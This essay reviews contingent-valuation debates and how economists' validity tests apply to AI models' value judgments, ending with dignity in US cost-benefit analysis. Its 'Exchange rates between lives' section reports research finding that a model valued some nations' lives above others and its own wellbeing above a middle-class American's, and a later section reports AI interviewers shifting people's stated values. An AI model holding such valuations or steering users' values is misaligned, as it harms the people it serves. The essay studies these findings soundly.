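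A scope test checks whether people value more of a good at least as highly as less of it. Researchers can run it without knowing the good's true value, so they can also apply it to an AI model's judgments. Carson found 30 comparisons between separate groups in which willingness to pay responded to scope. In two large face-to-face surveys, one about the pesticide DDT off Los Angeles and one about conserving land at Kakadu in Australia, people would pay almost twice as much for the larger programme. Kahneman and colleagues object to the Los Angeles test. The smaller programme helped two obscure kinds of fish, while the larger one also helped bald eagles and peregrine falcons, so the higher payments may show only that people prefer those birds to the fish.

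Researchers even disagree about how many studies pass the scope test. Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013) say in *From Hopeless to Curious?* that contingent valuation studies tend to pass, while a 2012 review by Desvousges and two co-authors found that only a little over a third passed outright. Whitehead (2024), in *They doth protest too much, methinks*, gives a reason to distrust the second count. The review classed one of Whitehead's studies as "mixed" because it reported the versions of the analysis in which the scope effect disappeared. It classed another as a pass, but a journal referee had made the authors remove similar analyses from that one.

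Passing a scope test can also mean very little. Kahneman and colleagues cite a survey on the risks of chlorinated drinking water in which the risk rose 600-fold and willingness to pay rose only about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. In another survey, people would pay only 28% more to protect 57 wilderness areas than to protect one. Economic theory does not require payments to rise in proportion, since a second wilderness may matter less than the first. Whitehead recommends reporting the percentage rise in willingness to pay for each 1% increase in the good, which is about 0.2% for the water survey. Willingness to pay does rise with the risk, but a designer who needs to know how much a tenfold improvement is worth would learn little from that.

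### Adding up the parts

Diamond, Hausman and colleagues proposed a stricter test. Suppose a household would pay $40 to protect one wilderness area and, once it has paid and that area is safe, $30 to protect a second. It should then be willing to pay about $70 to protect both at once. Answers to the researchers' survey about wilderness areas in Montana failed this test. In *Contingent Valuation*, Diamond and Hausman (1994) said they knew of no survey that had passed such a test. They thought the problem was that respondents lacked preferences, not that the questionnaires were poor, so they expected little from better survey design.

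The starkest failure came from changing the steps people followed to reach a value. In a study by Kemp and Maxwell, people would pay $85 for protection against oil spills off Alaska when they considered it alone. Other people first gave a total for environmental programmes and then divided it among narrower causes, and they allotted 29 cents to the same protection.

Carson replies that the adding-up test requires respondents to imagine something odd, because they must value the second area as if they had already received and paid for the first. People also fail the test with familiar goods, as students did in one experiment with coffee and pizza. This counts against the charge that surveys create the inconsistency, but the inconsistency is still a problem for anyone who wants consistent values to put in an objective. Haab and colleagues deny that adding-up is the definitive test of contingent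 valuation. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2016), in *From Curious to Pragmatically Curious*, agree with them that the debate is still open but stress the limits of current methods.

Those three critics had published an adding-up test in 2015. They separately estimated the value of a whole environmental programme and of each of its four parts, and the values of the parts added up to more than the value of the whole. Whitehead objected that the votes were too erratic to support any conclusion. Support should fall as the cost rises, but it sometimes rose instead. For one of the parts, fewer than half of the respondents would pay even the lowest amount. The critics replied with a list of 12 mistakes in Whitehead's analysis. Whitehead admitted one of them, which was treating an overlap between two confidence intervals as proof that the two values did not differ.

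Whitehead recalculated the interval for the whole programme using a method suited to ratios with an uncertain denominator. The new interval, $234 to $2,062, contains the parts' total of $1,114. The critics' simulation put the median for the sum of the parts at $4,904, about 24 times the median for the whole, but Whitehead's interval for the whole's median ran from $54 to $9,558. Intervals this wide would contain almost any total. Whitehead is right that the survey did not prove a failure, but it also gives no evidence that the values add up.

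The dispute arose from the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout, which spilled oil from a BP well into the Gulf of Mexico. According to Whitehead, BP paid for the critics' research. Whitehead worked for the state of Florida on its damage claim and also co-wrote a study that valued anglers' lost recreation using their fishing trips rather than survey votes. Its first estimate of the loss was $585 million. After Train challenged it, Whitehead and his co-authors published a correction with a best estimate of $78 million. Although the study used observed behaviour, modelling choices still changed its estimate more than sevenfold.

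### Saying yes without paying

People may promise money that they would not hand over, a problem known as hypothetical bias. In one study, researchers asked some people whether they would donate to keep water flowing in two Montana rivers where rare fish spawn, and asked a similar group for real donations. More people said they would give than gave, although those who gave donated about as much as the first group had promised. Arrow and colleagues also cite a survey about strawberries that overstated demand by as much as 50% at some prices. A later review of experiments found a median ratio of hypothetical to actual payments of 1.35, with a few far larger ratios.

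Carson doubts that we can learn much about a good survey from these experiments. In many of them, researchers repeatedly tell one group that nothing depends on its answers, whereas people taking a contingent valuation survey should be told that their answers have consequences. Donations raise a separate problem because someone who wants the rivers protected has a reason to promise money, which encourages the charity to launch an appeal, and then a reason to let others pay. Under a compulsory tax, that person can't leave the payment to others.

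Carson and colleagues also compared survey values with values inferred from behaviour, such as how far people travel to go fishing or how much more they pay for a house near an amenity. Across 616 comparisons in 83 studies, the survey values averaged 0.89 times the behavioural ones. Carson acknowledges that publication bias has distorted this literature, with results bunched near equality or at very high ratios. The comparison also covers only goods whose value can be inferred from behaviour, and very little passive-use value can be inferred that way.

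Ballot measures provide a closer test. In a few American cases, researchers have asked survey questions worded almost identically to a real ballot measure, and Carson reports that the survey results matched the votes well. The surveys underestimated support when researchers counted "don't know" as no. Because such ballots often involve both use and passive-use values, these comparisons are the best evidence that people can answer a hypothetical vote much as they would a binding one. They provide less evidence about whether voters would have responded sensibly to a programme ten times the size.

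### Paying to gain and accepting to lose

In a contingent valuation survey, people state what they would pay to gain a good or what they would accept to give it up. Economists at first expected the two amounts to be similar for most goods in these surveys. A permit to hunt geese, for example, is a tiny part of a hunter's wealth, so owning one should hardly change what it is worth to that hunter. Yet Banzhaf describes early studies in which willingness to accept was 4 to 16 times willingness to pay.

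The gap matters because, as Arrow and colleagues explain, compensation is the correct measure of harm that has already happened. They still told researchers to ask what people would pay, because they expected people to exaggerate the compensation they would need. If the compensation people required for the Exxon Valdez spill had been four times what they would pay, the $3 billion estimate would have become $12 billion.

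Hausman treats the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept as a defect of the method, but Carson argues that theory predicts it. Hanemann showed in 1991 that the two measures can differ widely for a public good with few substitutes. If money cannot buy anything much like the lost good, a modest payment will not make up for it. Carson adds that a review found similar gaps in surveys and in market-based tests. Kahneman and others found gaps even for coffee mugs and chocolate bars, and attributed them to a dislike of losses. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler, however, reported that the gap disappears after training and practice. Haab and colleagues consider the matter far from settled.

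If Hanemann's explanation is right, the gap should be widest for goods that nothing else can replace, such as, perhaps, a long relationship with one carer. Designers who give such a good a single exchange rate in an objective have to decide whether the person is entitled to it. Asking a client what she would pay for privacy treats it as something she lacks. If she has a right to it, the question should be what she would accept to give it up, and she may answer that no sum would be enough. The cause of a loss can matter too. Kahneman suggested that people would want compensation if the government spoiled a scenic view, but would expect to pay to save the same view from an insect.

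### Votes against the question

Some people vote no even though they value the good. Economists call these votes protest answers. Arrow and colleagues note that a respondent may think the tax falls unfairly, doubt that the programme would work, dislike taxes in general or believe that the oil company should pay. Others may regard any trade of money for the good as taboo.

The analyst has to decide how to handle protest votes. Suppose that, of every 100 people who voted on the marsh at each cost, ten voted no in protest. Counting them as ordinary no votes leaves the median at $60. Dropping them raises support from 73% to 81% at $20 and from 27% to 30% at $100, and the median rises to about $71. The first method treats a belief that polluters should pay as evidence that the marsh is worth little. The second assumes that the protesters would otherwise have voted like everyone else, though their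 answers give no evidence of this.

The panel wanted researchers to ask everyone why they voted as they did. It also wanted them to offer a "no-answer" option and record whether those who chose it were roughly indifferent, needed more time or information to decide, preferred some other way of deciding, or were bored. Even with these reasons recorded, the analyst must still decide what number to use. The panel warned that removing protest votes along with other awkward answers could leave a sample of "interested and specially instructed quasi-experts" who no longer represented the public.

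### Opinions expressed in dollars

Hausman concludes that many respondents are "essentially inventing their answers on the fly". Kahneman and colleagues argue more specifically that people answer these surveys by expressing an attitude, a feeling for or against something, on a scale that happens to be in dollars. An economic preference compares whole bundles of goods and takes account of their amounts, whereas an attitude attaches to one thing at a time, depends on how it is described, and often rests on a typical example. Someone who hears about the oil ponds may picture one exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers, and that picture is the same whether 2,000 birds die or 200,000.

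Kahneman and Ritov tested the idea on 1,441 visitors to a science museum in San Francisco. The visitors read headlines about 37 public problems, such as pollution that threatened the peregrine falcon, each with a proposed remedy. Some said what they would pay, while others rated the problem's importance, their political support for the remedy or the satisfaction they expected from contributing. The order of the 37 problems was much the same on every measure. The ranking by payment correlated at 0.84 with the rankings by support and by satisfaction, and at 0.76 with the ranking by importance.

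Those correlations do not settle the question, because people with consistent economic preferences would also support the programmes they would pay most for. In a study of punitive damages, Kahneman and colleagues gave 28 cases of corporate wrongdoing to 899 adults eligible for jury service. The ranking of cases by dollar award had a correlation of 0.92 with the ranking by how severely people wanted to punish the firm. The participants were not stating what they would pay for a good, but they too used dollars to express a strong feeling.

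Preference reversals are the best evidence against the view that people have settled preferences. People rated the satisfaction they would get from helping to solve two problems, damage to coral reefs and a rise in a cancer among the elderly. The reefs scored higher than the cancer (3.54 to 2.84) when people judged each problem before seeing the other, but lower (3.24 to 4.18) when they judged it second. Kahneman and colleagues explain that people first compare reefs with other environmental problems and the cancer with other illnesses, and consider which kind of problem matters more only when they see both. Ratings of importance reversed in the same way, so asking for ratings instead of dollar amounts does not remove the difficulty. A developer who collects ratings of AI answers one at a time could have the same problem.

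Defenders reply that survey design can separate an attitude from a preference. People can express an attitude without giving anything up, but if they vote on a proposal with a stated cost and believe the result could raise their taxes, they have a reason to weigh that cost. Kahneman and colleagues accept that the standard theory may still apply to more consequential decisions, and Carson argues that a good survey presents such a decision. Critics also say that people are paying for the "warm glow" of doing good. Bishop (2018) finds little evidence that this explains why answers barely vary with scope, and argues that at least some kinds of warm glow belong in the valuation anyway.

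Hanemann concedes more, accepting that people may construct their values during the survey, as shoppers do with unfamiliar products. He says the important question is whether the construction is stable. When psychologists recorded people thinking aloud as they struggled to reach a figure, Solow remarked that the respondents sounded like him in the grocery store.

Better design does seem to reduce empty promises, but the evidence that it produces the right response to quantity is weaker. Payne and colleagues had 190 people complete five surveys of realistic length and detail, and the rankings by payment and by simple rating scales were still very similar. In another experiment, Kahneman and Ritov varied the species at risk and the size of its decline. People took account of both but added the two effects together, so a steeper decline raised the payment by about the same amount whether they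 loved the species or hardly cared about it. Saving more animals should count for more when each animal matters more, so answers like these could pass a scope test and still give the wrong exchange rate.

### Is some number better than no number?

Diamond and Hausman asked this question in the subtitle of their 1994 article and answered no. They would rather officials weigh a benefit without a figure than use a figure from a contingent valuation survey. The strongest reason is that a survey figure looks like any other once it enters a calculation. An official who reads that a bird is worth 4 cents cannot tell that a different version of the same questionnaire would have produced a value one-ninetieth as large. A written description of the dead birds at least makes it clear that their value is a matter of judgment.

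Carson answers that a missing benefit counts as zero, as EPA's critics later argued, and that a rough survey can show that zero is badly wrong. Even if the Exxon Valdez study overstated the loss tenfold, the public would still have paid $300 million to prevent such a spill, 75 times the estimated value of lost recreation.

Arrow and colleagues suggested a way to ask less of respondents. The government would first agree on dollar values for a few standard oil spills, small and large, perhaps with a jury of experts. Respondents in later surveys would say only whether they would pay more or less to prevent a new spill than to prevent one of the standard ones. Arrow and colleagues expected these comparisons to be more reliable because market researchers had found that surveys measure relative demand better than absolute demand, though the dollar values would still have to come from the experts.

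Carson's answer is strongest when a decision depends on whether a loss is large or negligible. A weighted sum also requires an estimate of how much value saving a second bay adds to saving the first, and on that question Diamond and Hausman's doubts are better supported.

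## Checking value judgments that have no right answer

Economists couldn't check a survey's estimate of the Alaskan coast's value against a true value, so they developed other ways to tell good answers from bad ones. AI developers have the same problem when they ask which care plan is better for a particular client. Unlike a mathematics problem, this kind of question has no answer key, so developers can't measure the accuracy of the preference labels they collect from people or the verdicts they collect from a model. Alexander and Kling (2026) argue in *Validity Without Ground Truth* that developers should borrow the economists' tests.

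### What makes a judgment valid

A judgment has content validity if the question describes the goods, the costs and the decision clearly enough for the answer to be about them. If a form asks care managers which plan is "better organised", their answers are poor evidence of which plan respects the client's dignity, however carefully they answer. A model's verdict has a further weakness, because the model may be recalling a published study instead of judging the case.

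Construct validity has two parts. Theoretical validity means that answers change when something relevant changes, but not when only irrelevant details do. Adding privacy to a care plan, with nothing else changed, should never lower a manager's or a model's evaluation of it, and swapping the order of the plans on the page should make no difference. The scope test checks theoretical validity. Convergent validity means that different ways of measuring the same value agree. If a manager rates Plan B higher but picks Plan A in a direct comparison, the developer does not know which plan the reward model should score higher.

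Criterion validity is how well a measure agrees with another measure that is closer to the truth. To test for it, economists compare survey answers with real payments or binding votes. A developer could compare managers' labels with what clients say after a month under each plan. The developer could also compare a model's verdicts with what the model does when it runs the schedule itself.

Economists also check whether an answer stays the same when the question is repeated (reliability), whether the question rewards honest answers (incentive compatibility) and whether people believe their answers matter (consequentiality). Repeating a question is easy with a model. The other two checks are harder to apply because a model never pays the tax it votes for, but Alexander and Kling connect them to known problems with models, which may tell users what they want to hear and may behave differently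 when the stakes seem real.

### Six models vote on clean water

Alexander and Kling tried the tests on a published survey in which households in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins voted on policies to improve water quality, each with a yearly tax for five years. Alexander and Kling gave the survey's text to six models and told each one that it was advising a family of four. The role matters because an adviser who recommends paying less for a larger benefit than for a smaller one has made a mistake, whereas a person who would pay that way may just be confused.

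Nine policies combined three kinds of improvement with three areas: the family's own watershed, a distant one of the same size, and a region about 25 times as large that included the family's home. Six models voted ten times on every policy at each combination of ten taxes, from $20 to $3,000 a year, and three family incomes, from $35,000 to $200,000, for a total of 16,200 votes. Willingness to pay was the lowest tax at which fewer than half the votes were yes.

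Some models barely responded to price. For a family on $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times in the first round, even at $3,000 a year, and GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time at that price. We can't infer an exchange rate between clean water and money from a model that votes yes at every price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to price for the distant watershed but hardly at all for the family's own. Only the two newest models in the study, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, turned clearly against the policies as the tax rose, voting yes 0% and 8% of the time at $3,000.

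The models did better on scope. When one policy delivered everything that another did and more, only Haiku ever valued it less, and it did so once, by a margin that chance could explain. Errors were more common when one policy covered a larger area. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the whole region below the single watershed inside it in five of eight comparisons, while Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every comparison that Alexander and Kling could score. In 69 comparisons, willingness to pay never fell as income rose, though the $3,000 ceiling hid many of the values for the richest family.

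Convergent validity, the agreement between different measures of the same value, was weaker. When Alexander and Kling asked the four older models to name the highest acceptable tax, Haiku's median answers ran from $575 to $1,650, although it had approved $3,000 in every vote for a poorer family. Letting the models reason first multiplied Haiku's answers by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3.

The newest models also gave much higher values than people did. These are the estimates for raising water quality by one level, in dollars a year, at an income of $75,000, which is about the average among the people surveyed:

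| | Own watershed | Distant watershed | Whole region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,155 | 462 | 1,463 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1,623 | 925 | 2,066 |
| People surveyed | 316 | 165 | 300 |

Across all nine policies, Sonnet 5's values averaged about four times the human ones and Terra's about six times. A 10% rise in income also raised the two models' willingness to pay by roughly 10% to 22%, compared with usually well under 10% in surveys of people.

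The table also shows that passing the test can mean little. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed, but both would pay only about 27% more to improve a region 25 times as large. Their separate values for the family's own watershed and one distant watershed add up to more than their value for the whole region. This is a looser check than a proper adding-up test, but the gap is wide. People valued the whole region about the same as their own watershed, so an adviser that copied them exactly could fail the test that both models passed. Developers have to decide whether to treat human answers as the target or as a flawed measurement of it.

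Alexander and Kling conclude that passing these tests shows that a model's answers are coherent, which is necessary for trusting them but does not make them correct. Sonnet 5 and Terra both passed, yet Terra's value for the family's own watershed is 40% higher than Sonnet 5's. A model could even pass without considering the water at all, by recommending a fixed share of income and reducing it with distance. The failures are also somewhat uncertain, because Alexander and Kling did not swap the order of the yes and no options. A tendency to pick one of them could explain why some models ignored the price.

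### Asking for the same value in two ways

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested convergent validity more strictly. They gave a model a description of what someone wants from a flight, an apartment or a hotel, then asked it for the most that person would pay for an item. They also showed it two priced offers and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

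If both kinds of answer are based on the same set of dollar values, each can be calculated from the other. Suppose a model says that someone would pay up to $200 for one hotel room and $260 for another. If the rooms cost $150 and $180, the person would come out $50 ahead with the first and $80 ahead with the second. The second room's price could therefore rise by $30 before the person stopped preferring it. If the model answers $10 when asked directly how much the price could rise, no single value for each room can fit all its answers.

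Ford and colleagues asked each of six models 300 questions, 15 times each, and looked for the dollar values that best fit all the answers. They let each item take any value, so a failure could not come from a poor formula for combining its features. No model passed overall, and five failed in all nine groups of questions. The remaining error averaged 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. In 2% to 13% of the comparisons, depending on the model, the model clearly favoured opposite offers under the two kinds of question. In those cases, a booking agent would choose a different room depending on how its developer had worded the question.

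Qwen 3.6 27B failed in only four groups, but it also had the largest error for hotels, so its answers were probably too erratic for the test to detect every inconsistency. Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, and people might be just as inconsistent. Their test also assumes that some sum of money can compensate for any difference between two offers. Refusing any payment for a loss of privacy violates that assumption, but it should not count as an inconsistency.

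A developer can infer dollar figures from a model's choices instead of asking for them. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two hotel rooms for a user in 240 different cases. They estimated the weight of each feature in the choices and divided it by the weight on price, as a designer can divide one weight in a reward function by another. The models' choices implied that access to the hotel's club was worth HK$849 to HK$1,874 a night, compared with HK$437 in an earlier study of hotel guests. They implied a value of only HK$116 to HK$511 for a harbour view, which the guests valued at HK$771.

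These values depended heavily on presentation. When the researchers rephrased the prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro's values stayed fairly steady, GPT-4o's varied more, and some of Llama 3.3 70B's became negative, implying that a good view was undesirable. Swapping the order of the rooms raised GPT-4o's value for the view from HK$116 to HK$365. Shortening the description of the club roughly halved its value in all three models. Adding two sentences about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets nearly doubled the value of the view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the others. A reward model trained on such choices could put extra weight on privacy just because its description was long.

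Information about the user could make the implied values absurd. When Gemini was told that the guest's employer was paying for everything, its choices implied that club access was worth HK$92,562, although no room cost more than HK$3,200. The figure was so high because the calculation divides by the weight on price, which was close to zero because price had little influence on those choices.

### Exchange rates between lives

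Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied the same reasoning to human lives. They gave a model two outcomes, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. After asking in both orders, they gave each outcome an average utility, μ, and a spread, σ, chosen to reproduce the model's choices as closely as possible:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

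The function Φ, the cumulative form of the bell curve, turns the gap in utility into a probability. The Bradley-Terry formula does the same with a slightly different curve. Larger models fitted this pattern better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

To find exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantity, N, of each good and fitted a curve:

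U(N) = a ln N + b

Two quantities trade evenly when their utilities are equal. Suppose a is 1 for lives in both Japan and the United States, and b is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States. One Japanese life then has a utility of 2.3, and so do about ten American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3. That is roughly the rate Mazeika and colleagues reported for GPT-4o. They also found that it valued Pakistani lives above Chinese lives, Chinese lives above American ones, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They described these rates as "deeply ingrained biases".

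The curve affects what the rates mean. Under it, going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from 1 to 10, so 90 more people count for no more than nine, much as 200,000 birds counted for little more than 2,000 in the oil-pond survey. The curve also turns small differences in utility into large differences in the rate. If b for Japan falls from 2.3 to 1.4, one Japanese life trades for four American lives instead of ten.

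Banning neutral answers also affects the results. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o valued lives from different countries equally when it could choose a neutral answer, and unequally on a four-point scale without one. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), between 48% and 100% of the stated preferences from 24 models were "equal preference" or "depends" when those answers were available. The forced choices still need explaining, since an indifferent model choosing at random would produce exchange rates between lives near one. But consistently favoring some lives in forced choices is weak evidence that a model would sacrifice ten people for one, especially if it calls the lives equal when it can.

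The rates also change with the task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) had five models make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The 50 outcomes stayed in broadly the same order, but the median exchange rate changed by a factor of 2.47, about the same as the fall from ten lives to four. Rephrasing the prompt had a much smaller effect, so a developer who tested a rate only by rewording the question could think it far more stable than it is.

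### From stated values to behaviour

Criterion validity requires evidence about what models do. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models' answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, matched their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This shows agreement between two kinds of answer, which is closer to convergent validity.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work for outcomes with higher fitted utilities. For seven models, the utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. In each prompt, the researchers told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others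 low. Other models, which were not shown the outcome at stake, judged the entries and preferred those written for high-ranked outcomes 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

The models could have done better, because entries won 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged effort. The promised outcome could also matter, since work for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against work with no cause attached. The fitted utilities therefore described the models' choices well but did not work as incentives. A model that treated the sponsor as fictional would have had little reason to respond, so the result does not establish how models would act with real lives at stake.

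*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared three models' answers on 15 preference tasks, ten established and five new, with their behaviour in three games about shared resources. All three models gave a partner's payoff about as much weight as their own in the tasks but close to none in the games, where they also generally showed less concern for the environment. Poor planning can't fully explain the difference, because the models earned more for themselves than their answers predicted even in the final round, when there was no future to plan for.

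A model's choices can also mislead about its preferences because they depend on how it makes decisions. A small contribution to a common fund may mean that the model gives little weight to its partner, or that it did not plan far enough ahead to account for the benefit of contributing. Abels and colleagues estimated preferences together with several decision-making habits, including short-sighted planning, repeating the last move and occasional random choices. This joint model predicted new choices better than one that assumed near-perfect decisions, and estimates from one game helped to predict behaviour in the others. They caution that the method does not uniquely separate preferences from decision-making, because different combinations of the two can explain the same behaviour.

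The games involved tokens rather than lives, but the same problem affects the rates in *Utility Engineering*. That method treats inconsistent choices as noise and any consistent tendency as utility, so a ten-to-one rate could reflect a habit of answering, a valuation, or both. The rate is a useful warning about how a model may answer similar questions, but a developer who wants to know how the model would allocate medical aid needs to test it on that task.

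### An interviewer that changes the answers

Developers may also use a language model to interview people about their values, and the conversation can affect what people say. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026, *Deflecting the Value Compass*) ran a preregistered experiment with 200 American adults. Each participant wrote advice on three real dilemmas, including one about a better-paid job in another city and a partner who liked their current city. After each dilemma, participants rated how closely they resembled descriptions of people with various values.

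Only the second dilemma involved AI. Fifty participants each talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and another 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The models had instructions to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value. Even so, people who talked to a model shifted more towards personal aims over social ones than those who read the summary. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a measure built from six-point ratings, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, which is a small to medium effect. Most of it came from higher ratings for self-enhancement, the group of values that includes achievement, while concern for others hardly fell.

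By the third dilemma the difference had disappeared. Participants' opinions of the model did not predict how far they had shifted, so asking people whether they found an AI interviewer fair would be a poor way to detect its influence.

The cause of the shift is uncertain, since people spent a median of 3.7 minutes longer on the second dilemma if they had a conversation, and the extra thinking time may account for some of the change. All three dilemmas set personal aims against social ones and concerned other people's lives. The study also did not test whether people's values before or after the conversation represented them better.

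Even a brief shift in someone's values matters if a developer records them during the shift. A daughter who talks through her mother's care with an AI interviewer might give privacy a weight that she would change an hour later, and the scheduler could apply it for months. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring people's values by an independent method before the conversation, or measuring them again after a delay.

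## Dignity in cost-benefit analysis

Surveys and interviews can measure the weight people give a good only if the good can have a weight. Immanuel Kant gave a reason to doubt that dignity can. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he distinguished things that have a price, which can be replaced by something of equal worth, from things that have dignity, which are above all price and have no equivalent. He thought that skill and hard work have a price, and that morality has dignity, as do human beings because they are capable of morality.

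### From Kant's distinction to a weighted sum

The distinction suggests a short argument against putting dignity in an objective:

1. What has dignity has no equivalent.
2. Whatever enters a weighted sum has an equivalent, because the weights fix how much of one attribute makes up for a loss of another.
3. So what has dignity cannot enter a weighted sum.

The first premise is about persons, who on Kant's view keep their dignity even when they are humiliated. But when a care agency says it wants to "protect dignity", it usually means it wants humiliations to be fewer and less severe. Someone can agree that no client has an equivalent and still ask whether raising the share of private, consensual care from 80% to 95% is worth giving up three tasks a day. The premise also doesn't help when dignity is at stake on both sides, as when a carer has time to wash only one of two clients in private.

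Whether the second premise is true depends on what "equivalent" means. In *Partial Valuation in Cost–Benefit Analysis*, the legal scholar Rowell (2012) gives the example of a person who would pay $5 to wake up to birdsong. The person would make that exchange, but the $5 does not capture everything they value about the birdsong. Rowell calls the $5 a partial valuation and the part it leaves out a remainder. If an equivalent is only something a person would accept in exchange, the second premise is true. Kant, however, meant something that can replace the original without any loss. The argument uses the word in both senses, so its conclusion does not follow.

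A value given up in a trade-off still matters after the decision. A manager who gives up some of a client's privacy to fit in the client's medication may apologise and look for a way to avoid doing it again. A system that maximises a weighted sum treats two outcomes with the same score as interchangeable, so it has no reason to apologise or look for an alternative unless the designer gives it one.

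### Changing the risk of an indignity

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis also reply that a policy changes how often indignities happen and does not sell anybody's dignity. Governments already reason this way about death. Posner and Sunstein (2017), in *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, point out that when US agencies use the value of a statistical life, they are pricing small risks of death rather than life itself. Similarly, a rule requiring larger toilet rooms reduces how often a wheelchair user has to ask someone for help.

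This reply works best when officials do not know whom the harm will affect and when someone else, or bad luck, will cause it. Suppose a care agency makes one intimate visit a day to each of 1,000 clients. If it lets the share of private, consensual visits fall from 95% to 94%, ten more people a day will lack privacy or consent. In the yearly plan this is a change in frequency, but by the morning of the visits the scheduler has chosen which ten people will be affected. The decision is then hard to describe as a change in risk, and some people would treat dignity as an absolute limit instead.

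### What US agencies may consider

President Obama's Executive Order 13563, published in the Federal Register (2011), allows agencies to adopt a regulation only if its benefits justify its costs, and requires them to measure both as accurately as possible. Agencies may also consider, and discuss in words, "values that are difficult or impossible to quantify", including human dignity, equity, fairness and distributive impacts. The order does not explain how a benefit described in words can justify a cost in dollars.

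Executive Order 13563 appears to still be in force. It supplements Executive Order 12866 of 1993, which President Trump has kept and extended to independent agencies, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026). The Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review* records that Trump revoked a different order on regulatory review, President Biden's Executive Order 14094 of 2023. Neither source mentions a repeal of 13563. The order only permits agencies to consider dignity, so an agency may leave it out unless another law requires otherwise.

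### A dollar figure for preventing rape

In 2012 the Justice Department issued national standards to reduce sexual abuse in prisons, jails and juvenile centres. The department's *Prison Rape Elimination Act Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2012) put the cost of full compliance at $468.5 million a year and estimated that more than 209,400 people were victims of such abuse in 2008. It used two methods to set a value on preventing abuse.

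The willingness-to-pay model came from a survey in which Mark Cohen and colleagues asked people whether they would vote for a programme to prevent one in ten crimes of a given type in their community, at a stated cost to each household. They used the answers about "rape and sexual assault", which the survey did not define, to calculate a value of about $310,000 per rape in 2011 dollars. The department applied this figure to the most serious category of abuse of adults in prison. As with the drowning birds, the figure depends on whether people would pay more to prevent more harm. If households would pay the same to prevent one rape in five as to prevent one in ten, the value per rape would fall by half.

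The victim-compensation model estimates how much money would make up for the harm to the victim. It adds medical care, lost work and other costs to an amount for suffering, which researchers estimate from jury awards and settlements. Because cases that reach court are not typical, the researchers worked out how awards vary with a victim's expenses, age and other characteristics, then used that pattern to predict an award for a typical victim. In the study the department relied on, suffering and lost quality of life made up $171,389 of the $201,865 cost of the rape of an adult outside prison. After adjusting for prison conditions and repeated assaults, the department arrived at $480,000 for an adult and $675,000 for a juvenile in the most serious categories.

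The department described the largest cost to victims as pain, suffering and "loss of dignity". A jury awards one sum for all three, so nobody can say how much of the $480,000 is for dignity.

The department also had to decide whether to adjust the survey value because the victims were prisoners. It refused to lower the value to reflect the possibility that the public might care less about prisoners, because Congress had passed the law partly to counter that attitude. One organisation asked it to double the value, arguing that the government has a special duty to people it locks up. The department accepted that prison rape has a constitutional dimension but found no data from which to calculate an increase. Both were moral decisions about what the number should represent, which the survey could not have settled.

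### Break-even analysis

The department did not know how many assaults its standards would prevent, so it used break-even analysis to calculate how many fewer victims there would have to be for the benefits to equal the costs. The answer was 1,671 a year, which implies an average value of about $280,000 per victim across all types of abuse. Other combinations of methods gave answers from 1,667 to 2,329. Readers who distrust the dollar figures can still use the analysis, because even if the department's values were ten times too high, about 17,000 fewer victims a year would be enough, or roughly 8% of the 2008 total.

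Two years earlier, the department had used break-even analysis the other way round, with a known quantity and an unknown value. A new standard required single-user toilet rooms to have enough floor space for people to move from a wheelchair onto the toilet from the side, which is safer and often lets them manage without help. The rule came four months before Obama's order, so the department instead cited the 1993 order's references to equity and distributive impacts. Posner and Sunstein report that the department valued the time saved, about five and a half minutes a visit, at a little under $10 an hour.

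For rooms whose doors open outwards, the costs still exceeded these benefits by $32.6 million a year. The Department of Justice's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in State and Local Government Services* (2010) estimated that people with the relevant disabilities would use the rooms 677 million times a year:

$32.6 million ÷ 677 million visits = $0.048 per visit

The standard's benefits therefore equal its costs if safety, independence and the avoidance of stigma and humiliation are together worth just under 5 cents a visit. The department believed they were worth far more, and wheelchair users would very likely agree.

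Rooms with doors that open inwards were a closer case. They cost more to alter and fewer people would use them, leaving a shortfall of $19.14 million a year, or $2.20 for each of 8.7 million visits. The department said that this figure "approximates, and probably understates" the value to wheelchair users. By saying "probably", it admitted considerable uncertainty. Someone who would readily accept a figure of 5 cents might want to ask some wheelchair users before accepting $2.20.

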